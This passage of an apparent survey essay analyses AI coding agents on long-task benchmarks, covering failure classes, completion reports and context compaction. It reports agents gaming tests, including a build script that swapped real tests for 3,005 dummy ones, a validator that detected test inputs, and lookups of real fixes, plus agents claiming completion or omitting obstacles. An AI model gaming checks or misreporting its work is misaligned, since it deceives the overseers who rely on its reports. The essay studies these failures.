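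*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because its agents keep working after a failure. The benchmark follows seven open-source projects through 98 steps. Agents scored above 80% when they started each step from the project's real code, but no more than 38% when they built on their own earlier code. This score gives partial credit, combining the share of required tests that an agent fixes with a penalty for tests it breaks. When building on its own code, the best agent completed 13.4% of steps with no failed tests. The largest drop was on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

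Deng and colleagues also tracked each test that an agent broke. In later steps, a growing share of the failures carried over from earlier steps, although agents did repair some of the damage. Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate while broken features accumulated. This is the best available evidence that carried-over errors matter, but it may exaggerate the number of separate mistakes, since one early bug can lower the score of many later steps. Working on one project for a long time also had an advantage. In the first half of a project, after some initial exploration, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than when they started the same step fresh.

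*SlopCodeBench*, by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), only partly separates the two causes. Its 36 tasks start from an empty workspace and have 196 steps in total, and none of the 15 models completed a whole task. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of steps, or 28.1% not counting the tests carried over from previous steps. So in almost half of the cases where its new work was correct, the step failed because something older didn't work. But the agent was always building on its own code, so neither figure distinguishes a step that is hard in itself from an easy one made hard by bad earlier code.

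The same study casts doubt on one form of carry-over, the idea that agents fail because their code becomes too messy to extend. The code did become messier, with the share of its complexity in overly complicated functions rising in 77% of runs, compared with 53% of the human projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined. But when they told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, that share fell from 49% to 21% and the model passed 9.2% of steps instead of 14.8%. The lower pass rate may be due to chance, especially since the 14.8% comes from the model's best run. Still, if messy code were a major cause of failure, tidier code should have raised the pass rate.

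Lam, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Chain* from 155 successive upgrades to nine Python packages. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour. In the table, a dash means that a benchmark's main results include no clean-start test.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Steps | Best result on the agent's own code | Result from clean code | Continues after a failed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
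| Multi-step SWE | 69 | 574 | 18.5% of tasks | – | Yes |
| EvoCode-Bench | 26 | 227 | 54.0% of steps, in any of four attempts | 76.7%, same model | No |
| SWE-Milestone | 7 | 98 | 38.0%, with partial credit | Over 80% | Yes |
| SlopCodeBench | 36 | 196 | 14.8% of steps | – | Yes |
| SWE-Chain | 12 | 155 | 60.8% of tests for new behaviour | – | Yes |

The best results for agents working on their own code can't be compared, because the benchmarks count success differently and test different models. The clean-start comparisons used models from before the summer of 2026, so nobody has shown how much of Claude Opus 5.5's failure on Multi-step SWE comes from its own earlier mistakes.

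### Errors that agents repair

The premise that agents never repair a failure is the easiest to refute. Agents routinely run their code, see an error and fix it. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its failures, its chance of getting through a step rises from p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p at 99% and r at 90%, the result is 99.9%. The chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%.

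Repair matters even more if one applies the compounding argument to an agent's individual actions. On EvoCode-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 needed about 590 turns for a full task and completed 42.3% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts. If each turn had carried an independent 1% risk of a fatal mistake, that figure would have been about 1%. Either mistakes are much rarer than that, or, more plausibly, the agent corrects most of them.

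Giving an agent one chance to fix its code can clearly improve its results. When Lam and colleagues did this for code that wouldn't run properly, the share of new-behaviour tests that Claude Opus 4.6 passed rose from 38.8% to 44.3%. Its precision, which falls when an agent breaks features that used to work, rose from 51.3% to 64.9%.

The strongest counterexample to simple compounding comes from MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark from April 2026. An agent rebuilt a biology toolkit, a job estimated to take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. An agent with a constant failure rate and a half-life of 16 hours would have a 3% chance of completing two 40-hour weeks of work and almost no chance of completing 17 weeks.

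Agents rebuilt several of MirrorCode's other programs but failed on some, so the benchmark doesn't show that they can do any job of that length. The task also makes mistakes unusually easy to find, because an agent copying an existing program can compare its output with the original's. On Multi-step SWE, agents often stop with time left because they wrongly believe they have finished, and only the hidden tests reveal the mistakes. Compounding therefore predicts success better when mistakes go unnoticed than when they show up at once. In many stages of a break-in they show up at once. For example, an attacker who tries a stolen password learns immediately whether it works.

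## How agents fail on long tasks

Agents fail in very different ways. Some write code that doesn't work. Others make a small mistake and test too little to find it, stop while they know something is still broken, or give up on the task and try to pass the tests by cheating. These failures need different remedies. Extra instructions might keep an agent from quitting early, but they won't teach it how to write a compiler.

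### SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 20 projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Eight are rewrites of existing software, including a C compiler built from scratch in the programming language Rust and a Rust version of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. The reference for the Kubernetes project has about 216,000 lines. Five projects are working copies of products such as Slack and Excel, and the other seven are machine-learning and optimisation problems.

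An agent has between 2 and 10 hours, depending on the task, and doesn't know the time limit. Most tasks include some tests that the agent can run any number of times, but stricter hidden tests decide the result. For several of the product copies, a second agent also opens the finished program in a browser and tries to use it. One copy of Slack passed the tests of its inner workings, but users couldn't get past the registration window.

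Desai and colleagues ran 13 pairs of model and harness five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No pair solved more than 30%. In *SWE-Marathon*, a talk about the benchmark, Desai puts the best result at 26%.

Scores have risen a lot since June 2026. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported 42% for its own model Kimi K3 and 40% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had scored below 30% in the original paper, so some of the rise probably comes from changes to the test. According to *Kimi K3*, the model's information page, Moonshot used the tasks as they were before an official update and recalibrated the speed targets for those that need a graphics chip. The newest scores come from *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), a launch announcement by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. On version 1.2 of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.1%, GPT-6.2 Sol 68.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 58.1%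 and Grok 4.7 7.9%.

Opus 5.5 does well here but solved just 18.5% of the tasks in Multi-step SWE, the benchmark of chained requests, because the two benchmarks grade work differently. SWE-Marathon grades a project once, at the end, so the agent can find and fix its mistakes at any point before then. On Multi-step SWE, fixing a mistake in a later step is too late to save the run.

### What went wrong in 526 runs

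To find out why runs failed, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of 746 failed runs on ten of the tasks. They excluded 141 runs in which the harness or test environment crashed before the agent did anything and 79 with too little evidence for a confident verdict, leaving 526.

| Class | What belongs in it | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | Code that doesn't build, uses the wrong method or lacks required parts | 219 | 41.6% |
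| Timeout | The agent was still working, with nothing fit to submit, when time ran out | 165 | 31.4% |
| Cheating | The agent tried to get around the tests | 81 | 15.4% |
| Early stopping | The agent ended the run before finishing | 40 | 7.6% |
| Poor self-checking | The agent tested its work, but with inadequate tests | 21 | 4.0% |

MiniMax M2.7 produced a faulty implementation when asked to write a fast version of a calculation used in predicting protein structures. It misread the layout of one table of numbers. The mistake had no effect on the default example, but the program crashed on other inputs.

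Claude Opus 4.7 stopped early in one run while building the C compiler. Near the end of its time, it saw that 778 of the 780 visible tests passed, labelled the work final and submitted it. The task requires every test to pass, so the run scored zero.

The example of poor self-checking comes from the same model. Its task was to extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. The model wrote its own test loop, which reported 34,212 passes and no failures. But the official tests also include invalid programs that the interpreter has to reject, and the loop silently accepted them.

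Knowing that a run timed out doesn't explain why the agent failed to finish. GLM 5.1 spent its full three hours working on a tool that helps programmers write Java, but the tool answered only 42.8% of the main test requests correctly, and several of its functions were barely implemented. More time might have helped, but the agent was far from finished.

Many runs fit more than one class and are assigned to one by a fixed order of priority. Any evidence of cheating puts a run in the cheating class, whatever else went wrong. GPT-5.5 was the only judge and also one of the models tested, and Desai and colleagues did not measure how often another judge would agree with it. The ten tasks include none of the product copies. All 526 failures come from models that solved less than 30% of the benchmark, so the mix of failures may be different for models that now solve most of it.

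### Why almost every failure involves weak checking

Besides choosing one class, the judge noted whether the agent's own testing had left a gap. It found one in 524 of the 526 failed runs (99.6%). This rate is less informative about agents than it looks, because it follows largely from what a failed run is. A run fails when the hidden tests find a fault, and the agent would have found that fault too if its own tests had been equally thorough. Nearly every failed run must therefore contain a gap in testing.

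Desai and colleagues conclude only that better testing could plausibly have exposed the defects before submission, but exposing a defect does not fix it. The agent with 778 passes had already identified its two failures, and GLM 5.1 would not have completed its Java tool by testing it more. The judge considered weak checking the main reason for failure only in the 21 runs of the smallest class. The share of failures due to weak self-checking lies somewhere between 4.0% and 99.6%, and this analysis can't narrow that range.

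### Reports of completion

Multi-step SWE shows the problem more clearly, because Zeng and colleagues examined how each step ended and what the agent reported. Its agents have a timer showing how much time is left for each step, but they seldom use all of that time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step used between 24% and 37% of the available time and left well over an hour unused. The exceptions were Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro, which often worked until time ran out.

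The agents' final reports help explain why they stopped. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label the last messages from a sample of 2,157 passed and failed steps. They withheld which model had written the messages and whether the step had passed. A second round of labelling on 209 of the steps matched the first about 95% of the time.

| Final report on a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| Work complete, no gap named | 52% |
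| Specific failing checks or missing features named | 26% |
| No final report | 19% |
| Time limit given as the reason for stopping | 3% |

In 26% of failed steps, the agent named a fault in its work but stopped anyway, typically with 66 minutes left. It might not have been able to finish the work in that time, since an agent may stop because it has no other fixes to try.

A "clean" report, one that lists no gaps, is weak evidence of success. Steps with a clean report still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Zeng and colleagues' figures imply that steps without a clean report failed about 77% of the time.

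This varies a lot between models:

| Model | All steps that failed | Steps with a clean report that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

Reports from Opus 5.5 mentioned a gap in 68% of its failed steps and those from Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model's rate exceeded 37%. A report that mentions no gap is therefore useful evidence of success if it comes from Opus, but almost none if it comes from Grok. Even so, a one-in-four chance that a step reported as complete is broken is too high for important work without supervision.

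Not all of these reports involve a missed bug. Most failed optimisation steps involve correct code that is too slow, and an agent that doesn't know the speed it has to beat can report such a step as complete.

An agent may also fail to report a problem it ran into. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in two of its tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles from their reports, such as a needed file they couldn't find. Extra instructions in Codex made these omissions much rarer, which suggests that the models were already able to report the obstacles.

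### Tests that repeat the mistake

Agents on Multi-step SWE typically stop once the public tests or their own tests pass. The public tests are only samples. One task is to write a program that works out where the parts of a web page go. Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floats (elements such as pictures that text flows around) wrong. Two public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden tests.

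An agent bases its code and its tests on the same reading of the specification. If it misreads a rule, both will contain the same mistake, and the code will pass however many of these tests the agent adds.

While building an email server, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a faulty test and then changed the server's code to fit it. The test was for the command that moves a message to another folder, and it had the command's arguments in the wrong order. The correct order was in a standards document in Qwen's workspace.

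In other failed runs, the agent saw evidence of a defect and explained it away. While working on a library for three-dimensional scan data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation calls for zero. It accepted the result because the previous release's code behaved the same way, then stopped with more than three hours left. While modernising an old Python program, Fable 5.1 ran a tool that checks whether code uses data types consistently. The tool flagged 11 methods, and the agent judged them acceptable.

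Successful runs of the same steps mostly differed in what the agents compared their work with. They used an *independent reference*, something that could contradict the agent's own reading of the task:

- **Secure connections.** Claude Opus 5.5 had to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It found a standard set of conformance tests in the local package store, got them running and fixed the bugs they exposed. Gemini 4 Argon tested its version only against OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, and failed.
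- **Debugging data.** The task concerned DWARF, a format that links a compiled program back to its source code. One agent compiled the same programs with versions 4 and 5 of the format and compared the results. The comparison exposes an error that Fable 5.1 left in place in a failed run.
- **An old web application.** GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component that nobody had asked it to touch, and two web requests went to the wrong place as a result. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade, compared the application with the original, noticed the difference and undid the change.

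The TLS case shows that a good reference has to be independent and also cover the cases in which the agent's code might be wrong. OpenSSL is a separate program written by other people, but connecting to one program that follows the protocol correctly tests only part of the protocol.

These are selected cases, and Zeng and colleagues don't count how often successful and failed runs used such a reference. Stronger models may both write better code and choose better tests, in which case the reference would explain less of their success. That explanation fits less well with the cases in which the agent found a specific bug by comparing its work with the reference.

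An attack agent often gets immediate feedback on whether a stage has worked, but some mistakes produce none. An agent that has misjudged how the defenders monitor their network may continue to act as if it were undetected, much as Fable continued to rely on its mistaken assumption about floats.

### Attempts to cheat

Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 runs on SWE-Marathon for cheating. A language model read what the agent had done in each run and gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant that the agent had taken at least one suspicious action, such as probing the tests or opening a file of solutions. A score of 0.85 or more meant that the submitted work itself contained a deliberate way around the tests.

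By this measure, agents tried to cheat in 13.8% of runs and submitted the result in 10.2%, or 132 runs. None of those 132 runs passed. Some models cheated much more often than others. The four models in the table each had 200 runs.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Runs with cheating in the submitted work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 1 |

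In one attempt at the Kubernetes task, Gemini had to get at least 3,000 tests to pass with no failures. After about 25 actions, the agent concluded that it couldn't do the work honestly. The graders would restore the original test files before running them, so it wrote a build script that would take effect after the restoration, empty the real tests and add 3,005 dummy ones. The graders' checks detected the tampering.

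Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more subtly on the WebAssembly task, after a lot of legitimate work. It was supposed to write a component that recognises invalid programs, but its component checked whether the request came from a test that expected a rejection and, if so, rejected the program. The code looked like an ordinary validator. The cheat failed because the graders rebuild that part of the test from the official specification, so the memorised answers no longer matched.

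Cheating is tempting partly because it takes less work. On the same task, cheating attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs. Other testers have also seen models cheat, including METR with GPT-5.6 Sol. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a set of benchmarks for other parts of a programmer's job, needed new data in July 2026 because models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up the real fixes. When the models couldn't find the fixes in the project's history, they searched the internet and the source files of installed packages.

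There were zero successes on SWE-Marathon largely because its creators had agents attack the tests before release and closed 12 loopholes this exposed. Zeng and colleagues did much the same for Multi-step SWE, whose early tests were easy to fool. In one, a program that only stored and repeated its earlier answers seemed to make an encryption function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution.

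The audit would count a cheat that left no trace in the record as an honest pass, so Desai and colleagues treat their cheating rates as lower bounds. Cheating can also involve skills that would be useful in a break-in. In the Kubernetes run, for example, the agent worked out the order in which a security check ran and found a gap after it.

### Partial credit

Under pass-or-fail grading, a compiler that handles 778 of 780 programs gets the same score as an empty file. Two other long-task benchmarks give partial credit.

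Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September 2026 version of FrontierSWE, which has 34 tasks and allows up to 20 hours for each. One task is to rewrite the version-control program git in another language, and another is to train a model that forecasts the weather. Each run earns between 0% and 100%, and the main score is the average over five runs per task. The 69.9% that Anthropic advertised for Claude Fable 5.2 in November is therefore an average score, not the share of tasks completed. A model could score about 70% by completing 70% of the tasks and achieving nothing on the rest, or by getting 70% of the way on every task. The leaderboard also lists the best and worst of the five runs, which gives some idea of how consistent a model is.

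Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divided each of 46 tasks into subtasks. They come from nine fields, among them software engineering, scientific computing and games. The score of a run is the weighted average of its subtask scores:

score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here each r is the score on one subtask, from 0 to 1, and each w is that subtask's weight. An agent that completes four of five equally weighted subtasks and half of the fifth scores 0.9. Li and colleagues count a run as a success if it scores 0.95 or above, so this run would fail, but its score shows how close it came.

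Seventeen models attempted each task once, for a total of 782 runs. Of these, 50 (6.4%) succeeded and 241 (30.8%) scored below 0.05. In the other 491 runs (62.8%), the models made some progress that a pass-or-fail grade would hide. Ninety of those runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, so near misses were almost twice as common as successes. The best model, Grok 4.5, succeeded on 28.3% of tasks and got a perfect score on 19.6%.

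Timeouts were far more common here than in the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Time limit | Failures at the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step SWE | 2 to 4 hours per step | 12% of failed steps |
| SWE-Marathon | 2 to 10 hours per task | 31% of the classified failures |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 90 minutes per task | 79% of unresolved runs |

The short time limit is the most likely explanation. Most agents in the last benchmark ran out of time before they would have declared the work finished. A few more minutes would rarely have been enough for them to succeed, since timed-out runs averaged scores of 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. The models were also older than those tested on Multi-step SWE. So a high share of timeouts mostly reflects the time limit the tester chose, and agents given more time may fail just as often by stopping too soon.

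Li and colleagues also found 14 "false finishes", runs in which the agent stopped on its own with a score of at least 0.75. Half were on one legal task, where seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but the task may contain a requirement that its instructions don't make clear, since all seven models stopped at nearly the same point.

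Partial scores are also flawed, because they can reward useless work. Desai and colleagues computed them for SWE-Marathon but warn against reading them as success, because a run that cheated can still earn points on the remaining tests. The value of partial progress depends on the task. Half a payment system is of little use, but an intruder who gets halfway through a company's network may already have copied its customer records.

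### Ability, training or harness

Incorrect code is the strongest evidence that agents fail because they lack ability. Faulty implementation was the largest class of failure on SWE-Marathon, and telling a model to be careful won't give it knowledge it lacks. Agents also need skill to check their own work. In the test-writing part of Scale Labs' SWE Atlas, agents must write new tests for projects that are missing important ones. The best models score under 45% on its 90 tasks. That figure probably understates how well they can find bugs, because the tests must also be tidy and stick to the behaviour in question.

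The harness most affects how agents behave when they get stuck. On SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 cheated in 24% of its classified failures in Codex and in 57% in Terminus 2, a plain open-source harness. Agents also seem to waste more time in Terminus 2, where 32% of their actions exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. CAIS found that the older GPT-5 gained 25 points on SWE-Bench Pro from Codex, far more than GPT-5.4 did, so the harness may matter less for stronger models.

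A harness could also target false reports directly, for example by keeping a run open until the agent has compared its work with something it didn't write, or by sending the agent back to work in the time left. Zeng and colleagues can't tell from their runs whether extra time would help, because failing agents rarely use the time they have. OpenAI's success with added instructions suggests that instructions can at least make agents' reports more honest.

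The clearest comparison of training methods is between two Cognition models, SWE-2 and SWE-2.1. Both started from Kimi K3 and were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. For SWE-2.1, Cognition used a wider range of short and long tasks and kept the length of practice runs steady, which allowed it to train for longer. SWE-2.1 scored 54.9% on SWE-Marathon, up from 32.5% for SWE-2. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, but both models had the same starting point, so the gain must come largely from what Cognition did afterwards.

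*Marathoner* (2026) describes a much smaller model, with nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After training for very long tasks, it beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on both FrontierSWE and SWE-Marathon. The result is less impressive because Gemini cheated in more than a fifth of its SWE-Marathon runs and scored nothing on those, which made it easier to beat for a small model that kept working honestly. Still, the result also supports the view that a model can learn persistence without becoming much larger.

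Training and ability are hard to separate, because training is how a model acquires its abilities. But the Cognition result shows that Kimi K3 had not already reached its limit on long projects. Training also improved performance on security work, which was among the practice tasks. The success rate on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack, rose from 12.1% to 27.3%.

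## Context windows and work that outlasts them

A long run can also fail because the agent no longer has something it read or decided hours earlier. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window, and a project that lasts for days produces far more. Some benchmark runs use tens or hundreds of millions of tokens, but most of those are the same text sent repeatedly, so comparing the total with a one-million-token window exaggerates the shortfall.

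### How a run fills the window

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. For each new action, the harness therefore has to send the model its instructions, tool descriptions and the whole history of the run, including every earlier reply and command output.

Tool use accounts for most of that history. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured what filled the context of agents working on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Tool output made up 56% of the tokens, and tool calls, which include the text of any file the agent wrote, made up another 28%.

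Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- The *context window* limits the size of a single call. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, put *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens, so it would fit in a one-million-token window.
- The *history* is everything the agent has read and written during the run, counted once.
- The *cumulative tokens* are the sum of what all the calls sent and received. Text from the first call counts again in every later call, and providers bill for it each time.

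Suppose each call adds 5,000 tokens and the harness always resends everything. The first call sends 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000 and the 170th 850,000. If each of n calls adds d tokens, then

cumulative tokens = d × n(n + 1)/2

| Calls so far | History | Cumulative tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 275,000 |
| 50 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| 170 | 850,000 | 73 million |
| 200 | 1 million | 100 million |

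After 170 calls, the provider has processed 73 million tokens, but the history still fits in a one-million-token window. A large cumulative count therefore doesn't mean that a run exceeded its context window.

Dividing the cumulative tokens by the number of calls gives a more informative figure, the average size of a call. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues recorded averages of 9.8 million tokens and 239 calls per run, or about 41,000 tokens per call. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports 8 million tokens and 154 calls for a coding model on SWE-rebench, or about 52,000 per call. If the history grows steadily, the last call is about twice the average size, so typical runs would end at roughly 80,000 tokens on the first benchmark and 100,000 on the second.

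Resending text costs less than the totals imply because providers cache it, meaning they store the results of processing it and charge less to reuse them. *The Endless Exam* (2026), a test of mathematical constructions, includes token counts for three models. The cache supplied 91% of the input tokens for one of them, GPT-6 Astra, and about 95% for another, Claude Opus 5.5. For the models Nguyen and colleagues studied, new input cost five to six times as much per token as cached input.

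### Token counts on SWE-Marathon

SWE-Marathon consists of 20 very large projects. The median run used 7.6 million cumulative tokens, the mean was 27.2 million and the largest run reached 877 million. These totals count a run's history again on each call, so they can be much larger than the history itself. For example, a run of about 1,750 calls whose history grew steadily to one million tokens would reach 877 million cumulative tokens. Desai and colleagues correctly describe such totals as far beyond what any context window holds. The largest run may well have outgrown its window, but its total alone isn't enough to establish that.

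Text written by the models made up only about 0.5% of all tokens, mostly because earlier text was resent, not because the agents did little work. In the example above, all the new text in the run amounts to 1.2% of the cumulative tokens, so the model's share could not exceed that even if it had written the whole history itself.

The harness had a large effect on token use. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 had a window of 400,000 tokens in Codex and a million in Terminus 2, so window size doesn't explain why it used more tokens in Codex. Cheating may explain some of the gap, since GPT-5.5 cheated more often in Terminus 2 and cheating takes fewer tokens than honest work.

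Runs that used more tokens didn't succeed more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. On one task, translating a robot-control model from one machine-learning library to another, successful runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed runs 9.0 million. On another task, the medians were almost the same.

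In many long runs, the agent made the same tool call several times in a row. One agent in Terminus 2 made an identical call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% in runs with the shortest streaks of repeated calls to 3.2% in those with the longest. Desai and colleagues conclude that agents' behaviour gets worse as the context grows. That may well be true, but an agent that is stuck for any other reason will also repeat itself, fill its context and fail, and the logs can't show whether the long context or the repetition came first.

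### Ways past the limit

*Compaction* replaces the earlier part of a run with a shorter summary so that the run fits in the context window. The harness usually does this once the history reaches a set size. A model summarises the older part, and the run continues with the original instructions, the summary and the most recent exchanges. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and Aider all work this way. In another agent, Cline, the model can also trigger compaction itself.

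A summary leaves out details, and the next summary usually covers the previous one as well as the new work, so the losses build up. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that an agent may assume that a mostly correct summary is complete and never reopen the file that contains the missing detail.

Some harnesses remove text without summarising it. One method, *masking*, replaces old tool output with a short placeholder but keeps the agent's reasoning and commands. Another, a *sliding window*, drops the oldest exchanges. Both leave the remaining text unchanged. But *SWE-Master* (2026) warns that a coding agent that loses its old tool output has to reread files or may guess what they contain. Masking only slows the growth of the history, so a long enough run will still fill the context window.

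An agent can also keep notes in files. The system in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) stores notes separately from the summary of the history, and a new note can replace an outdated one. Notes survive any number of compactions, but they contain only what the agent recognised at the time would matter later. Outdated notes can also mislead the agent.

If the harness keeps the full log on disk, the agent can search it. In *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a new agent starts with short files on the current state, past decisions and open tasks, then reads parts of the log as needed. Nothing is permanently lost, but the agent will search the log only if something suggests that it contains useful information.

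Finally, an agent can hand a subtask to a fresh agent with an empty context and get back a short report. The main agent's history then grows by only the length of the report. Anything the main agent leaves out of its instructions, or the fresh agent leaves out of its report, doesn't reach the other agent.

### Comparing the methods on software tasks

SWE-Marathon's figures seem to show that compaction hurts performance. In Terminus 2, none of the 71 runs that used summaries passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. If those 71 runs had each had an 8.9% chance of passing, all of them would fail only about once in 750 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

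But the harness summarised those 71 runs because their histories had become long, which happens when the task is hard or the agent is stuck. Four of the models in Terminus 2 had windows of about a million tokens, while Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.7, with windows of 197,000 to 262,000, would have needed summaries much sooner. The comparison pools all models and tasks, so it can't separate the effect of a summary from the reasons for making one. Without summaries, some of the 71 runs would have stopped when the window was full.

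*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tests five model configurations on the same SWE-bench Verified tasks with the full history, with all output more than ten turns old masked, and with summaries. With Qwen3-Coder, the strongest model tested, the solve rate was 53.4% with the full history, 54.8% with masking and 53.8% with summaries, and both masking and summaries cut the cost by half. Compaction rarely did harm in these tests. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, whose solve rate fell from 40.4% with the full history to 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries.

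Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with newer models and much smaller context limits, 16,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 128,000 on KernelBench, where the agent has to make programs for graphics chips run faster. Their method, CliffCompaction, keeps shortened copies of the agent's thoughts and commands, along with any tool output of up to 500 characters. It discards the result of the previous compaction each time it compacts again.

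| Method | Kimi K2.7, SWE-bench Verified | GLM 5.2, SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2.7, speed-up on KernelBench | Cost per KernelBench problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 72.8% | 72.9% | 2.86 times | $21.52 |
| Summaries | 70.3% | 70.3% | 3.47 times | $8.10 |
| Summaries and masking | 71.0% | 72.7% | 3.33 times | $12.84 |
| CliffCompaction | 71.3% | 72.6% | 3.58 times | $8.32 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the methods scored within three points of each other. The sliding window scored slightly higher than the rest there but lowest on KernelBench, where it was also by far the most expensive. Each time it drops an old exchange, the text after the gap no longer matches the cache, so the provider has to process that text again at full price. CliffCompaction beat ordinary summaries on KernelBench by a small margin, according to the team that developed it.

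The SWE-bench results are a weaker test of compaction than they seem. A KernelBench run can exceed a million tokens, which Nguyen and colleagues put at 15 to 70 times the median for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. A typical run on those two benchmarks is therefore about 14,000 to 67,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000, many runs would be compacted once or not at all, so it is unsurprising that Kimi K2.6 solved nearly as many SWE-bench tasks at that limit (73.3%) as with its full window (73.9%). At 8,000 tokens, it solved 67.6%.

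On KernelBench, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs without compaction filled its 256,000-token window before reaching their limit of 200 turns, half of them within 99 turns. The resulting programs were 1.3 times as fast as a standard version. With CliffCompaction, they were 2.2 times as fast after 200 turns and 3.6 times as fast after 400.

Belcak and colleagues went furthest in shortening the context. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on software and other tasks, and found that frequent compaction reduced accuracy little or not at all. Performance on long software tasks didn't collapse even when the models took only one action before each compaction. Shorter contexts also cost less to process. For three open models, producing a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token context as with a 16,000-token one.

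The evidence on searching old material is thinner. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench tasks with several methods of managing context. On the eight tasks that the model completed with every method, each method roughly halved the input tokens. One method scored old items by age, relevance and importance and brought back the best. It was not clearly better than dropping the oldest items, and it needed 285 extra model calls to rate importance. The comparison counted repeated commands rather than successful repairs, so it can't show whether searching helps an agent finish.

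### What a fresh agent needs to know

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured what a new agent loses when it takes over unfinished work. They interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A second agent then continued from the same files, with or without information about what the first had done. In some cases this information came as structured notes, with fixed fields for details such as the changed files, latest test results and remaining doubts.

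| What the new agent received | Solve rate, Qwen | Solve rate, Devstral | Input tokens, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 34.3% | 1.63 million |
| Files and full log | 52.5% | 49.2% | 0.81 million |
| Files and summary | 51.4% | 43.6% | 0.60 million |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% | 44.8% | 0.66 million |

With only the files, the new agent could see what its predecessor had changed, but not why it had made the changes or which tests had failed. It could usually work this out again, but used two to three times as many tokens. For Qwen, notes of about 10,000 characters saved at least as many tokens as the full log, which was typically almost nine times as long.

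The solve rates overstate how well the handovers worked, because at 61 of the 181 points the first agent had already solved the task and the second only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points with work left to finish, new agents with only the files succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, depending on the model. With the best form of information for each model, that rose to 24% to 28%. These were fairly small open models on tasks rated at 15 minutes to four hours of human work, so stronger agents may lose less in a handover.

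### Working worse with a full window

A model can also use its context badly long before the window is full. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the *effective context length* as the largest context at which a model is still reliable enough for a given kind of work. For the same model, this length can be long for finding a fact but short for working out the result of many changes.

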